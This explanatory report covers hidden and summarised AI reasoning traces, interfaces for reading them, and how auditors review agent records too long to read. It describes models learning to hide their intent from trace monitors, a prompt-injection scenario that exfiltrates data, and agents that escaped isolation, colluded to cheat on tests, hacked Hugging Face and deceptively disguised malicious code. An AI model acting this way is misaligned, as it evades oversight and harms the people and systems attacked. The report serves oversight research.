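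There are good reasons to believe the companies' explanation. Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of two of the experiments on reading traces, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of the raw text. He said DeepSeek-R1 writes 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem, which would take about an hour to read. Summaries were easier to follow in one of his experiments, though they did little to improve accuracy in others.

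If hardly anyone opens the trace, hiding it saves little reading time. A company that only wanted to spare its users the reading could put the raw trace behind a button, so that only people who wanted to see it would. Many of the developers in *Massive Regression* asked for this.

Anthropic's policy for Claude Sonnet 4 made more sense as a way to save reading time than its current one, because it condensed only the longest traces. The company now withholds short traces too, even those that would take a few seconds to read. Summaries can also be longer than readers need. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model answers a question about the capital of France in six words, but the summary of its reasoning is 74 words long.

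Leaving out the summary shortens the wait for users watching the screen. Anthropic says the answer starts to appear sooner when the server doesn't have to send any thinking text first, and Cherny gave the same reason for the change to Claude Code. But a company could leave out the summary and still let users open the raw trace afterwards.

Progress updates are the feature that most clearly helps a reader with little time. Anthropic describes them as notes for the person watching the agent, but warns that models write fewer of them at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, which is when that person has the most to catch up on.

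### Protection from copying

A company can train its own model on the traces of a rival's better one, a technique called distillation. Traces are useful for this because they contain worked solutions as well as answers. OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding o1's trace, which Willison took to mean that it didn't want other companies training on its work. OpenAI's later guide to o3 and o4-mini, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, says only that the company restricts users to summaries "for safety".

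Anthropic now writes much more openly about the copying of its models. *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to extract the models' abilities. It argues that the copies could help with cyberattacks or weapons development, because they inherit the abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic encrypts its traces to prevent such copying. It also restricts how developers can edit conversations that contain encrypted thinking. This restriction applies to accounts created since August 31, 2026, and with Claude Fable 5.2 it applies to every account.

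Those rules inconvenience paying customers, some of whom have to rewrite working software. A company probably wouldn't impose them unless it took copying seriously. Copying also explains why users have no option to see the raw trace, since rivals could use it too. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic worries more about dangerous copies or lost sales, because either worry would lead to the same policy.

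Anthropic hasn't published figures on how much copying its measures prevent. In a Hacker News discussion that 0o_MrPatrick_o0 started, one commenter linked to an open Qwen model that someone had trained on thinking text from Claude Opus. If that text was summaries, then copiers can get some use from summaries too. Making summaries optional wouldn't do much to prevent this, because a copier can request them like any other customer. Speed is therefore a more convincing reason for the new default.

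Another reason Anthropic locks traces to the account that produced them is that a trace may repeat private information from the conversation, and a developer who shares a transcript can't check an encrypted field for it. This is a sensible reason to stop strangers from decrypting the trace, but not to withhold it from the customer whose information it may contain.

### Leaving the trace untrained

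One of OpenAI's arguments for hiding the trace is that it wants to monitor the trace for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if the model writes such plans down. If training punished the model for writing anything objectionable, it might keep the plan but stop mentioning it. In later research on monitoring, OpenAI reported that models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving when their traces are strongly supervised.

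So OpenAI doesn't want to train the model on what its trace should say. Without that training, the trace may contain offensive or dangerous text that OpenAI doesn't want users to see. OpenAI would rather hide the trace than train the model to clean it up, because that training would undermine monitoring.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that a company can't publish an untrained trace. DeepSeek published R1's, and a company could add a warning or limit access to adults or researchers. Still, public display probably does create pressure to tidy traces up. Commenters discussing Opus 4.6 recall that Anthropic applied some training pressure to the traces of Claude models before the 4.5 series, and they believe it has since stopped. Those earlier models include the ones whose traces Anthropic displayed most freely. This is only one company's history, and the commenters don't claim that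 Anthropic trained the traces because people could read them.

Hiding a trace doesn't guarantee that the company avoids training the model to change what it says there, either. The company could still reward the model for making the trace look harmless, and nobody outside could tell.

OpenAI's open gpt-oss models help to separate these motives. Rivals can already read their traces, so hiding the text can do little to prevent copying. Yet OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers who build chat services on these models not to show users the raw trace, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. It recommends showing a summary instead, written by a model that also blocks harmful content, as in ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't mention the reader's time in this advice, but it evidently has concerns about the trace's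 content that are separate from commercial secrecy.

### What developers lost

The strongest protests came from people who used the trace to correct the model's mistakes. Developers told VentureBeat and Google's forum that they could no longer see where Gemini had gone wrong and had to guess, repeatedly changing their instructions and rerunning the model. One wrote in *Massive Regression* that the trace sometimes showed a flaw in their own argument that the polite final answer had glossed over. Another complained that the summaries repeated the same paragraph two or three times. In *Agent replies/thinking/reasoning in IDE missing*, a thread about one of Google's coding tools, a user described reading the model's reasoning and adding rules in response.

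Kambhampati and his co-authors argue that a trace doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer, partly because models trained on false traces with correct answers can learn to solve problems just as well. But a developer can use a trace without fully trusting it. If the trace restates the task wrongly, the developer can reword the instructions and run the model again to see whether the output improves. This tests whether the wording was the problem, even if the trace was unfaithful.

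Two problems with Claude Code in 2026 show how a blank thinking display could make it hard for developers to tell missing reasoning from hidden reasoning. One user reported that Claude had invented details such as a version number. bcherny then wrote that Anthropic's records showed no reasoning on those turns and plenty on the turns Claude got right. Anthropic also found that a bug was deleting Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions. In both cases, Anthropic's engineers could see that reasoning was missing.

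In his reply to the Gemini developers, Kilpatrick agreed that the raw thoughts were valuable for their work and wrote that restoring them in AI Studio was "something we can explore". He also clarified that the API had returned no thoughts at all for several months, so summaries were an improvement for developers who used it. He could imagine raw thoughts eventually becoming "a critical requirement" for AI systems as they took on more complex work. As of September 2026, Google's API still offers only summaries, according to its documentation.

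Other objections are about money and security. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna described opening his session logs to inspect Claude's reasoning and finding 600 characters of encrypted text. He wrote that getting the full thinking required an enterprise agreement with Anthropic. In the Hacker News discussion of his post, one developer complained that customers can't tell when they are paying for a model to reason without making progress. They can see from the token count how much reasoning they paid for, but not whether it was useful.

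The same developer worried that an agent might read a web page with instructions hidden in it, follow them during its hidden reasoning, and send private data to an attacker, with no sign of this in the summary. Others replied that most tool calls run on the customer's own computer, where the customer can see them. But some tools, such as a built-in web search, run on the provider's servers, and for those the customer depends on whatever record the provider chooses to return.

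### Who else may read it?

A company's own staff and automated monitors can read the raw trace even when its customers can't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. But an outside auditor could make the same argument for access to the traces.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes that businesses using AI for critical work get full traces, researchers get enough data to test whether traces predict bad behaviour, and regulators get records they can audit. Researchers also need raw traces to check how accurate the summaries are.

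Showing raw traces only to a few vetted auditors would avoid most of the problems with publishing them. The auditors are much less likely than thousands of anonymous accounts to copy a model, and offensive text shouldn't bother them. A company might still feel some pressure to tidy up its traces, since a bad finding could be embarrassing. The time needed to read traces is no reason to refuse auditors access, because reading them is their job, although a long agent run would give them hours of text to read.

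European rules give regulators some information about a model, but not necessarily its traces. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model goes on the market. The report must cover their tests, their safety measures and any reports from outside evaluators, and include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. TNW points out that inputs and outputs are what remains when a model doesn't write its reasoning down.

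That possibility became more pressing in September 2026, when safety researchers noticed that OpenAI's Astra seemed to reason less in text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote that it appeared able to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed the change to a new technique that also improved the model's performance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" caused by confused reporting, and promised to write more about it.

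Pachocki and some of Greenblatt's fellow safety researchers had already agreed on part of the answer in a July 2025 position paper, published by about forty researchers from AI companies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood. The paper asked developers to measure each model's monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release the model. Outsiders could learn something from those results about a trace they aren't allowed to read. If a model doesn't write down its reasoning, even its developer has no trace to read.

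## What do summaries and visual layouts save the reader, and what do they lose?

Visual layouts make a reasoning trace more comfortable to read, but there is little evidence that they help people catch mistakes. In the one experiment where people clearly located more errors, the solutions had only four to seven steps. Summaries save much more time, about 18 of the 19 minutes it would take to read a 6,000-token trace, but they can leave out a sentence that would have changed the reader's mind. A summary with links to the original text can save most of that time and still let the reader find that sentence.

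### What readers find hard

For *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine heavy users of reasoning models before designing a tool for reading traces. Most were researchers, engineers or students in their twenties. The participants read a trace that contained errors, then tried to follow it, find the wrong steps and explain what caused them.

Three of the nine people complained that the trace was too long or had no summary. Four couldn't connect its conclusions to their premises, because the model kept correcting itself, branching off or jumping ahead. To find problems, one person first asked whether the plan was reasonable, another looked at the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. To check a claim, people searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

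Nine responses to an online survey are weak evidence about readers in general, but the complaints are useful because they call for different remedies. A summary shortens the text but may not show which premise a conclusion depends on. A diagram can show this dependence, but not whether the premise is true. A summary that keeps only the plan doesn't help a reader who is looking for signs of difficulty.

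### Four ways to rearrange a trace

One remedy is to divide the trace into sections and summarise them. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that splits a DeepSeek-R1 trace into numbered steps at its line breaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorts the steps into phases: defining the problem, working out a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. It also divides each phase into smaller parts, such as "try alternative", and writes a short summary of each. Readers see the phase summaries first, click on one to see its parts, and click again to read the model's exact words. One version of the tool shows the phases as coloured blocks that fill the screen, and the other shows them on a timeline where longer phases take up more space.

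In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the steps of short maths solutions but changed how they looked. They made an interactive text version, a version in simplified program code, and a graph that joins quantities with lines for the operations between them. All three show the problem next to the solution, list the known quantities, and give each quantity its own colour throughout. A reader who suspects a step uses the wrong number can check it against the list without rereading the problem.

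Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, looks for errors on the reader's behalf. It splits the trace into sentences, and a model identifies which earlier sentences each one relies on. The tool checks factual claims against evidence from the web. For logical steps, a model translates the sentence and its premises into formulas, and a separate program tests whether the conclusion follows. ReasonDiag shows sentences that fail either check in red, with arcs to the later sentences that depend on them, and marks sentences that express uncertainty in grey.

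The last remedy changes what the model writes. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models write self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and result. Readers can click on a premise to see where it came from, or correct a faulty step and have the model redo everything after it.

### Do readers catch more mistakes?

| Format | Catching mistakes | Time | Comfort |
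|---|---|---|---|
| Phases with links | 33 of 36 verdicts on the answer correct, 17 of 18 with raw text | No clear difference | 17 of 18 people preferred a layout |
| Interactive text, code or graph | 79–85% of wrong steps located, 66% with plain text | 58–60 seconds per solution, 65 with plain text | Mostly higher ratings than plain text |
| Error flags | No comparison with raw text | No comparison | 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps |
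| Self-contained steps | 62% of verdicts on the answer correct, 68% with ordinary steps | Not reported | 6.09 out of 7 for ease of use, 5.69 with ordinary steps |

The evidence is strongest for interactive formats. Zhou and colleagues had 125 American undergraduates each review ten solutions in one format. Their verdicts were correct 73.5% of the time with plain text, 80.6% with interactive text, 82.5% with code and 85.6% with the graph. But nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so anyone who marked everything wrong would have scored 90%. Locating the wrong step is a better test, because it takes more than suspecting that a solution is wrong. The graph did best on that test too, at 85.2% against 66.1% for plain text.

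It's hard to tell which feature helped, because the plain version lacked the colours and the list of quantities as well as the interactive controls. The three interactive formats also didn't differ clearly from one another. Lim and colleagues found that plain steps beat more structured formats for locating errors, but their formats changed how the model solved the problem, whereas Zhou and colleagues changed only the display. A design that keeps the steps simple and makes them easier to compare would be consistent with both results.

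The saving of about seven seconds could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for verdicts, step location and time, which is probably a copying mistake. Their separate comparisons between pairs of formats support the improvement in accuracy but not in speed.

Felder and colleagues' layouts helped people understand what the model was doing. Each of their 18 participants read one trace as raw text, one as blocks and one as a timeline. Participants' descriptions of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either layout and 1 with raw text. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". Median workload, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 12.5 with the blocks, 15 with the timeline and 20.5 with raw text.

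The layouts didn't help people judge whether the answer was right, but the problems were so easy that 17 of 18 verdicts were already correct with raw text. It was harder to find the step at which the model became confident in its answer. Thirteen people found it with the blocks, 11 with raw text and 8 with the timeline.

People learned from the layouts how much of a trace was rechecking. In the trace for a problem about the number of years between two events, 88% of the steps belonged to the checking phase. One participant noticed that in all three traces the model had solved the problem by the end of the second phase. A reader who only wants to check the derivation could stop there. Even so, people took about as long with the layouts as with raw text, possibly because they spent time exploring and clicking.

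Readers found Schröppel's self-contained steps easier and more useful, but there was no sign that the steps helped them check answers. Eighty people checked four answers to school maths problems, two of them wrong. Those given the new format were correct slightly less often, and only 13 of 37 recognized at least one wrong answer, compared with 24 of 43 in the other group. These differences could be due to chance. Schröppel also used a more lenient statistical test for the ratings than for performance, which made an improvement in the ratings easier to detect.

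The new format also increased the average trace from 345 tokens to 1,089 with the model used in the experiment. Some of the extra tokens are labels that the reader never sees, but the reasoning itself is also longer because each step has to repeat context to make sense on its own. Making each step easier to understand can therefore increase the total reading time.

Error flags could save the most effort if readers could rely on them. Chen and colleagues had people mark the wrong sentences in 13 traces, then compared the tool's flags with those marks. On average, the tool caught 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5 with a simple instruction caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. In a trace with ten wrong sentences, the tool, at its average rates, would flag eight of them, miss two and wrongly flag about 18 other sentences.

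Some traces were much worse. In one with 154 checkable statements, the tool found every error, but about 19 of every 20 flags were false. It had misjudged an early statement and then flagged many later ones that depended on it. Chen and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less than missed errors, because the reader can check a short list of flags instead of searching the whole trace. That makes sense when the list is short, but a reader may have to work through the logic behind a flag before dismissing it. One participant said that finding an error's cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

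Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it highly, but nobody did the same task with raw text, so the ratings can't show that it improved error detection.

Even without a tool, people disagree about where a real error begins. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had six annotators look for the first false step in AI solutions to hard physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves, which probably made the task easier than reviewing a real trace.

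### What a summary can lose

All four formats keep the reasoning steps available, whereas a summary on its own replaces them. Suppose that someone asks an AI agent how long solar panels on a village hall would take to pay for themselves. The agent writes a trace of 6,000 tokens, or about 4,500 words, mostly about the roof, the weather and the panels. It includes this sentence:

> I can't find the hall's electricity price, so I'll guess 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

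The panels cost $12,000 and produce 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 30 cents each, that saves $1,500 a year, so the agent answers that the panels will pay for themselves in eight years. A 150-word summary of the trace includes these lines:

> The model estimated the panels' yearly output from the size of the roof and local sunshine records. It multiplied this by the electricity price to find the yearly saving, then divided the installation cost by that saving.

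This summary describes the method correctly but leaves out the guess about the electricity price. If electricity costs 15 cents, the panels will take 16 years to pay for themselves. The guess takes up only 14 words of the trace, so a summary that gave each sentence space in proportion to its length would have less than half a word for it. A good summarizer has to recognize that this sentence matters far more than its length suggests.

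An omission like this is hard to detect from the summary alone. Checking each of the summary's statements against the trace wouldn't reveal it either, because they are all true. The reader has to notice that the summary doesn't say where the price came from.

Summaries also leave out false starts. If the model had multiplied two numbers wrongly and corrected itself a line later, most readers would gladly skip the mistake. But suppose it had first tried 15 cents, decided that 16 years sounded too long, and then raised the price to 30 cents. A summary that gave only the final calculation would hide that the model chose the price after seeing the result. It would also remove the signs of difficulty that one of Chen and colleagues' readers looked for.

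The summarizer can also make its own mistakes. If the summary had included the false claim that the model looked up the electricity price, anyone who opened the relevant passage could have seen the error. Errors like this are therefore easier to catch than omissions, if the reader has the original text.

A reasoning trace can drop a doubt partway through, before anyone summarizes it. One of Chen and colleagues' participants examined a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to recall a baseball player's statistics from 1977. The model wrote that it wasn't sure of a figure, but later treated the figure as established without finding any new evidence. A summary based on the later passage would report that passage accurately but still mislead the reader about how well supported the figure was.

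### How accurate are real summaries?

Very few studies have measured how well companies' summaries represent raw traces. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares the two for 18 traces from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all on problems from a 2025 maths competition.

In one case, the model had tentatively recalled a value before calculating it properly, but the summary presented the recollection as definite. Another summary left out almost everything a checker would need. It covered only the end of the trace, where the model was deciding how to format its answer, and contained no mathematics.

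In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. Smoothing could remove this detail, which matters to someone interested in faithfulness, though it may not matter to someone checking the maths.

These cases show that serious failures happen, but 33 traces from one competition are too few to estimate how often they happen. The cases also involve mathematics, where a reader can check the final answer in other ways. Summaries of an agent's work could be more or less accurate than these, and readers might find it much harder to notice when a summary leaves out a guess the agent made.

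Yeadon and colleagues describe a related experiment by Algaba and colleagues, which measured how useful summaries are for predicting whether an answer is correct. The benefit of summaries and traces depended heavily on whether the reader could see the original question and on how capable the reader was. This usefulness is different from the summary's accuracy, because a summary could be good evidence that an answer is correct and still leave out a guess made in the trace. Researchers could measure omissions more directly with open models by planting an admission of guessing in each trace and counting how many summaries mention it.

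### Following links back to the trace

A reader who has both the summary and the trace doesn't have to choose between them. Let s be the length of the summary in tokens, n the length of the trace, and p the share of the trace that the reader opens. Reading the summary alone costs s tokens. With links, the reader also reads a share p of n tokens, so the total is

tokens read = s + p × n

The solar panel summary has 150 words, or about 200 tokens, and the trace has 6,000. At 238 words a minute, the reading times are:

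| What the reader reads | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 200 | 38 seconds |
| Summary and 5% of the trace | 500 | 1.6 minutes |
| Summary and 10% of the trace | 800 | 2.5 minutes |
| Summary and half of the trace | 3,200 | 10 minutes |
| Whole trace without the summary | 6,000 | 19 minutes |

If the linked summary has length s, the trace has length n, and the reader opens a fraction p of the trace, the summary saves reading as long as s + p × n < n, or p < 1 − s/n. Here that limit is about 97%, so the summary saves reading unless the reader opens nearly all of the trace.

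Longer summaries save the reader less time. In the comparison with hidden reasoning, Claude's traces were about five times as long as their summaries. At that ratio, a summary of the solar panel trace would be 1,200 tokens long and take nearly four minutes to read. If the reader also opened 10% of the trace, the total would be 1,800 tokens, or 30% of the original.

Someone who wonders where the electricity price came from might open a 300-token passage about it, which is 5% of the trace, and find the guess in under two minutes. Opening a random 5% of the trace would give them only about a 5% chance of seeing it. Links are therefore most useful when the summary gives the reader a reason to follow a particular one. A reader is more likely to question the price after reading "It multiplied this by the electricity price" than after reading "it calculated the yearly saving".

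Labels for uncertainty, like the grey marks in ReasonDiag, could point readers to the guess even when the summary leaves it out. A search for "guess", "assume" or "not sure" could do the same and takes almost no reading, but it would miss the guess if the model wrote only "take 30 cents", as it might have. Error flags can also show readers where to look, although every false alarm raises p without revealing a mistake.

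The formula counts only reading time, not the time needed to click, work out where a passage fits and check whether it is right. This may be why Felder and colleagues measured no clear saving. They compared linked summaries with raw text, while the 559-person experiment by Fernandes and colleagues compared summaries without links to bare answers. Neither study tested whether adding links to a summary helps people catch more mistakes.

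For a closed model, only the company could build the links, and it would have to reveal the linked passages. Even then, readers could use the links only to check that the summary matches the trace, not that the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning.

Very long records take a long time to check, even with good links. Reading a 200-token summary and 10% of the average agent transcript in *Interlock* would take 27 minutes. Reading just 1% of a 20-million-token Vending-Bench run would take more than ten hours.

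## How do auditors review a record that is too long to read?

Auditors mostly have AI models read a very long record first, then read the passages the models pick out. The best-documented example is an investigation published on August 26, 2026 by Redwood Research and METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its three investigators could read only a tiny part of the record themselves, and the AI analysis they relied on was often wrong or hard to follow.

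### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. Agents that it had meant to isolate from the internet gained access to it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, mostly about how to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

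Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out what the agents had done and why. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. They also used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI to run its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on that model did most of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages about what they found.

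OpenAI kept some details of the transcripts' size confidential, so suppose that each had one million tokens:

hours = 1,300 × 1,000,000 × 0.75 / (238 × 60) ≈ 68,000

Reading the record would take one person 34 working years, and probably longer. If all three investigators had done nothing but read for twelve hours a day, they would have finished about four transcripts in six days.

Hiring more readers would help less than it might seem. Thirty-four people could read all the transcripts in a year for about $2 million, at $30 an hour. But each would read only 38 transcripts, and much of what mattered was how agents in different transcripts worked together.

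A model can read far faster than a person. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, 1.3 billion tokens would take just over three minutes. The investigators then had to read what the models wrote. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages would take about 35 hours to read, or roughly half of one person's time on site. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the published report at 91 pages, which would take about three hours.

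### Letting models read first

Wijk and colleagues' main method was AI triage, in which a model goes through everything and people read what it selects. The investigators first described a behaviour, such as an agent helping others with no clear benefit to its own task. GPT-5.6 Sol then read every transcript in pieces, listed the entries that best fitted the description, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked further into some transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and some of the passages behind them.

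They searched the whole set for twelve behaviours this way, but for three of them they didn't have time to read and use much of the output. Triage had made the transcripts manageable, but the write-ups were also long, so reading time was still the limit.

The investigators found mistakes in what they did read. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect other errors they haven't caught. They believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them.

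More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's account never made clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Anyone relying on either account would have underestimated how serious the behaviour was.

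The investigators also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents were misleading them on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed any.

Checking the analysis was slow because short excerpts made little sense alone. This was the first message on the main board:

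> zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA

It takes a few seconds to read, but to understand it, a reader must know that the agent's task was to exploit a particular bug, and that the bug was useless because the rest of the program ignored ("did not consume") its output. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of some joint project and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

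This makes links from a summary to the original text less useful than they are for an ordinary reasoning trace. Someone who follows a link to one line may have to read many pages around it to tell whether the summary is right.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". He writes that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but still didn't find the incident easy to understand. Each could fit only a tiny fraction of the record into its working memory, and he suspects that they had trouble getting useful analysis from their sub-agents.

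Greenblatt concludes that agents are getting better at large, unwanted projects faster than AI is improving people's ability to understand them. He adds that this case was easier than future ones may be, partly because the agents reasoned in ordinary language. He is judging from one exceptionally complicated incident, and testing his conclusion would take several comparable investigations.

Despite their complaints, the investigators say that without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The reading times support this. Greenblatt also thinks they worked out the overall story and got a fairly good picture of how the agents had reasoned on some important points, such as whether the agents knew their actions were unwanted. But the investigators are less confident in their findings than they would be for an incident simple enough to investigate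 by hand.

### Searching for words

A keyword search is the cheapest way to cut down a record, but the results give no hint of what the search missed.

The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues had on their first two visits came from a search like this. OpenAI looked for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or the vulnerabilities the agents used, and ended up with about 285 transcripts. The investigators didn't learn how OpenAI had chosen them until the second visit.

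To estimate how much the set left out, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and had an analysis agent search the set for the transcript in which each of the 15 had originated. The agent found the source of three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully and found the source of six. Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, so OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them to the set. Allowing for some that OpenAI missed, the set contained perhaps 30% of the activity the investigators were trying to explain.

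For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search that returned every transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. When the investigators drew another 100 messages, an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 and a likely source for six more. The investigators concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That conclusion is slightly too confident on this evidence alone, because one miss in 100 is consistent with a true figure as low as 95%. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators put the share of activity they could read at a little over 90%.

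The fuller set changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened. They discovered only on the third visit that one agent had organized hundreds of others into teams, and how the teams' projects fitted together. Greenblatt writes that they reached a decent understanding of many such points only on the last day of that visit. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. A report written at the end of it would have lacked details the investigators now regard as key, and they couldn't have known which ones.

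### Reading a random sample

Random sampling doesn't depend on guessing the right words or trusting a model's judgement. The auditor picks some transcripts by lot and reads them in full. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all transcripts, the chance that any one transcript lacks it is 1 − p. For a sample of n transcripts:

chance of meeting the behaviour at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows this for 30 transcripts, along with the number an auditor would have to read for a 95% chance. The reading times again assume one million tokens per transcript.

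| Share of transcripts with the behaviour | Chance of meeting it in 30 | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance | Time to read that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 59 | 1.5 working years |
| 1% | 26% | 299 | 8 working years |
| 0.1% | 3% | Nearly all 1,300 | Over 30 working years |

In a set of 1,300 transcripts, 0.1% is about one, so an auditor would have to read almost all of them to be fairly sure of finding it. Even a sample of 30 would take one person more than nine months to read.

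Sampling works well for common behaviour. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the main organizer. The true share could be from about 15% to 49%, but even 15% would mean the organizer was important.

Random sampling works badly for rare behaviour, which is often what a safety reviewer is looking for. One of the twelve AI searches looked for agents that considered warning a human about what was going on. It found between three and six examples in the whole set, and none of those agents gave a warning. If each example was in a different transcript, a random sample of 30 transcripts would have had a 7% to 13% chance of including at least one.

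The formula also assumes that readers recognize the behaviour when they see it. If they miss it half the time, the 79% in the table falls to 53%. Someone who reads 30 transcripts and finds nothing can be 95% confident only that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about one transcript in ten.

An auditor could sample short passages instead of reading whole transcripts, and cover many more agents in the same time. Wijk and colleagues did some of this sampling. But a random passage from these transcripts means almost nothing without the pages around it, as with the message about "no consumer".

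### Following one claim to its source

In the fourth approach, the auditor starts from a claim and works back to the lines that support it. This requires much less reading, because the auditor can skip everything unrelated to the claim. Greenblatt says he and his colleagues tried to check the most important claims by hand, and asked the analysis agents to present their evidence clearly enough for a person to judge.

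A small check can sometimes support a lot of analysis, without anyone having to read whole transcripts. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so an analysis agent wrote a program to estimate the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. The investigators then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. They also had the program make about 139,000 estimates of known times that they had hidden from it. The typical error was 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours.

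Claims about why an agent did something are harder to check, because they can't be checked against a clock. Auditors can trace them back only as far as the agent's reasoning trace, which may not be faithful, and sometimes not even that far. After leaving OpenAI, the investigators realized they had lost track of which agent had written one of the passages they describe. In another case, they couldn't tell from the AI analysis whether an agent had carried out a risky experiment it had agreed to.

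Readers of the published report can check even less of it against the raw traces. The investigators quoted over 100 passages from those traces in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI let them publish only 30 verbatim, and they had to paraphrase others.

The main weakness of this approach is that it can only test claims somebody has already made. Checking statements about the first 285 transcripts could not have revealed the missing 70% of the attack. The random draw of messages revealed the gap because it came from a separate record that OpenAI hadn't filtered in the same way.

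### Smaller audits

Few audits report how much raw reasoning people read. An exception is *Beyond benchmark scores*, a review by Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) for the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI sent them 29 raw traces of its model o3-mini-high attempting problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions. They asked 14 mathematicians to analyse the traces, or about two traces per mathematician.

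The mathematicians found faults that an automatic score would have missed. The model got 13 of the 29 answers right, but in a substantial minority of those cases it had partly guessed instead of solving the problem as intended. In one case it reached the answer using a correct conjecture that it didn't try to prove. About three quarters of the traces contained invented or misremembered material, such as garbled formulas. Twenty-nine traces are enough to reveal faults that common, but a fault that occurs in 1% of traces would have had only a 25% chance of appearing.

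Reading in this much detail was possible because there were few traces and each reader was an expert in the subject. Reviewing an agent's transcript might require an expert in each field it covers, and the Hugging Face transcripts were far longer than these traces.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more manageable record to review after agents targeted real people and organizations in some of its own tests in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff used automated scanning and expert reading to review all 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, which it had run with several models. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

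A random sample of 30 runs would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 10, but only a 25% chance of including the run that first raised the alarm, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. AISI found that run without reading any transcripts, because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. A log of what an agent did to the outside world can help an auditor decide where to read much more quickly than the agent's own words can.

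In July 2026, AISI wrote that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the results. That could mean reading every line or looking at a few suspicious cases. An earlier AISI study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covered 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. If they averaged 24 pages, one person would need about 5,400 hours to read every line.

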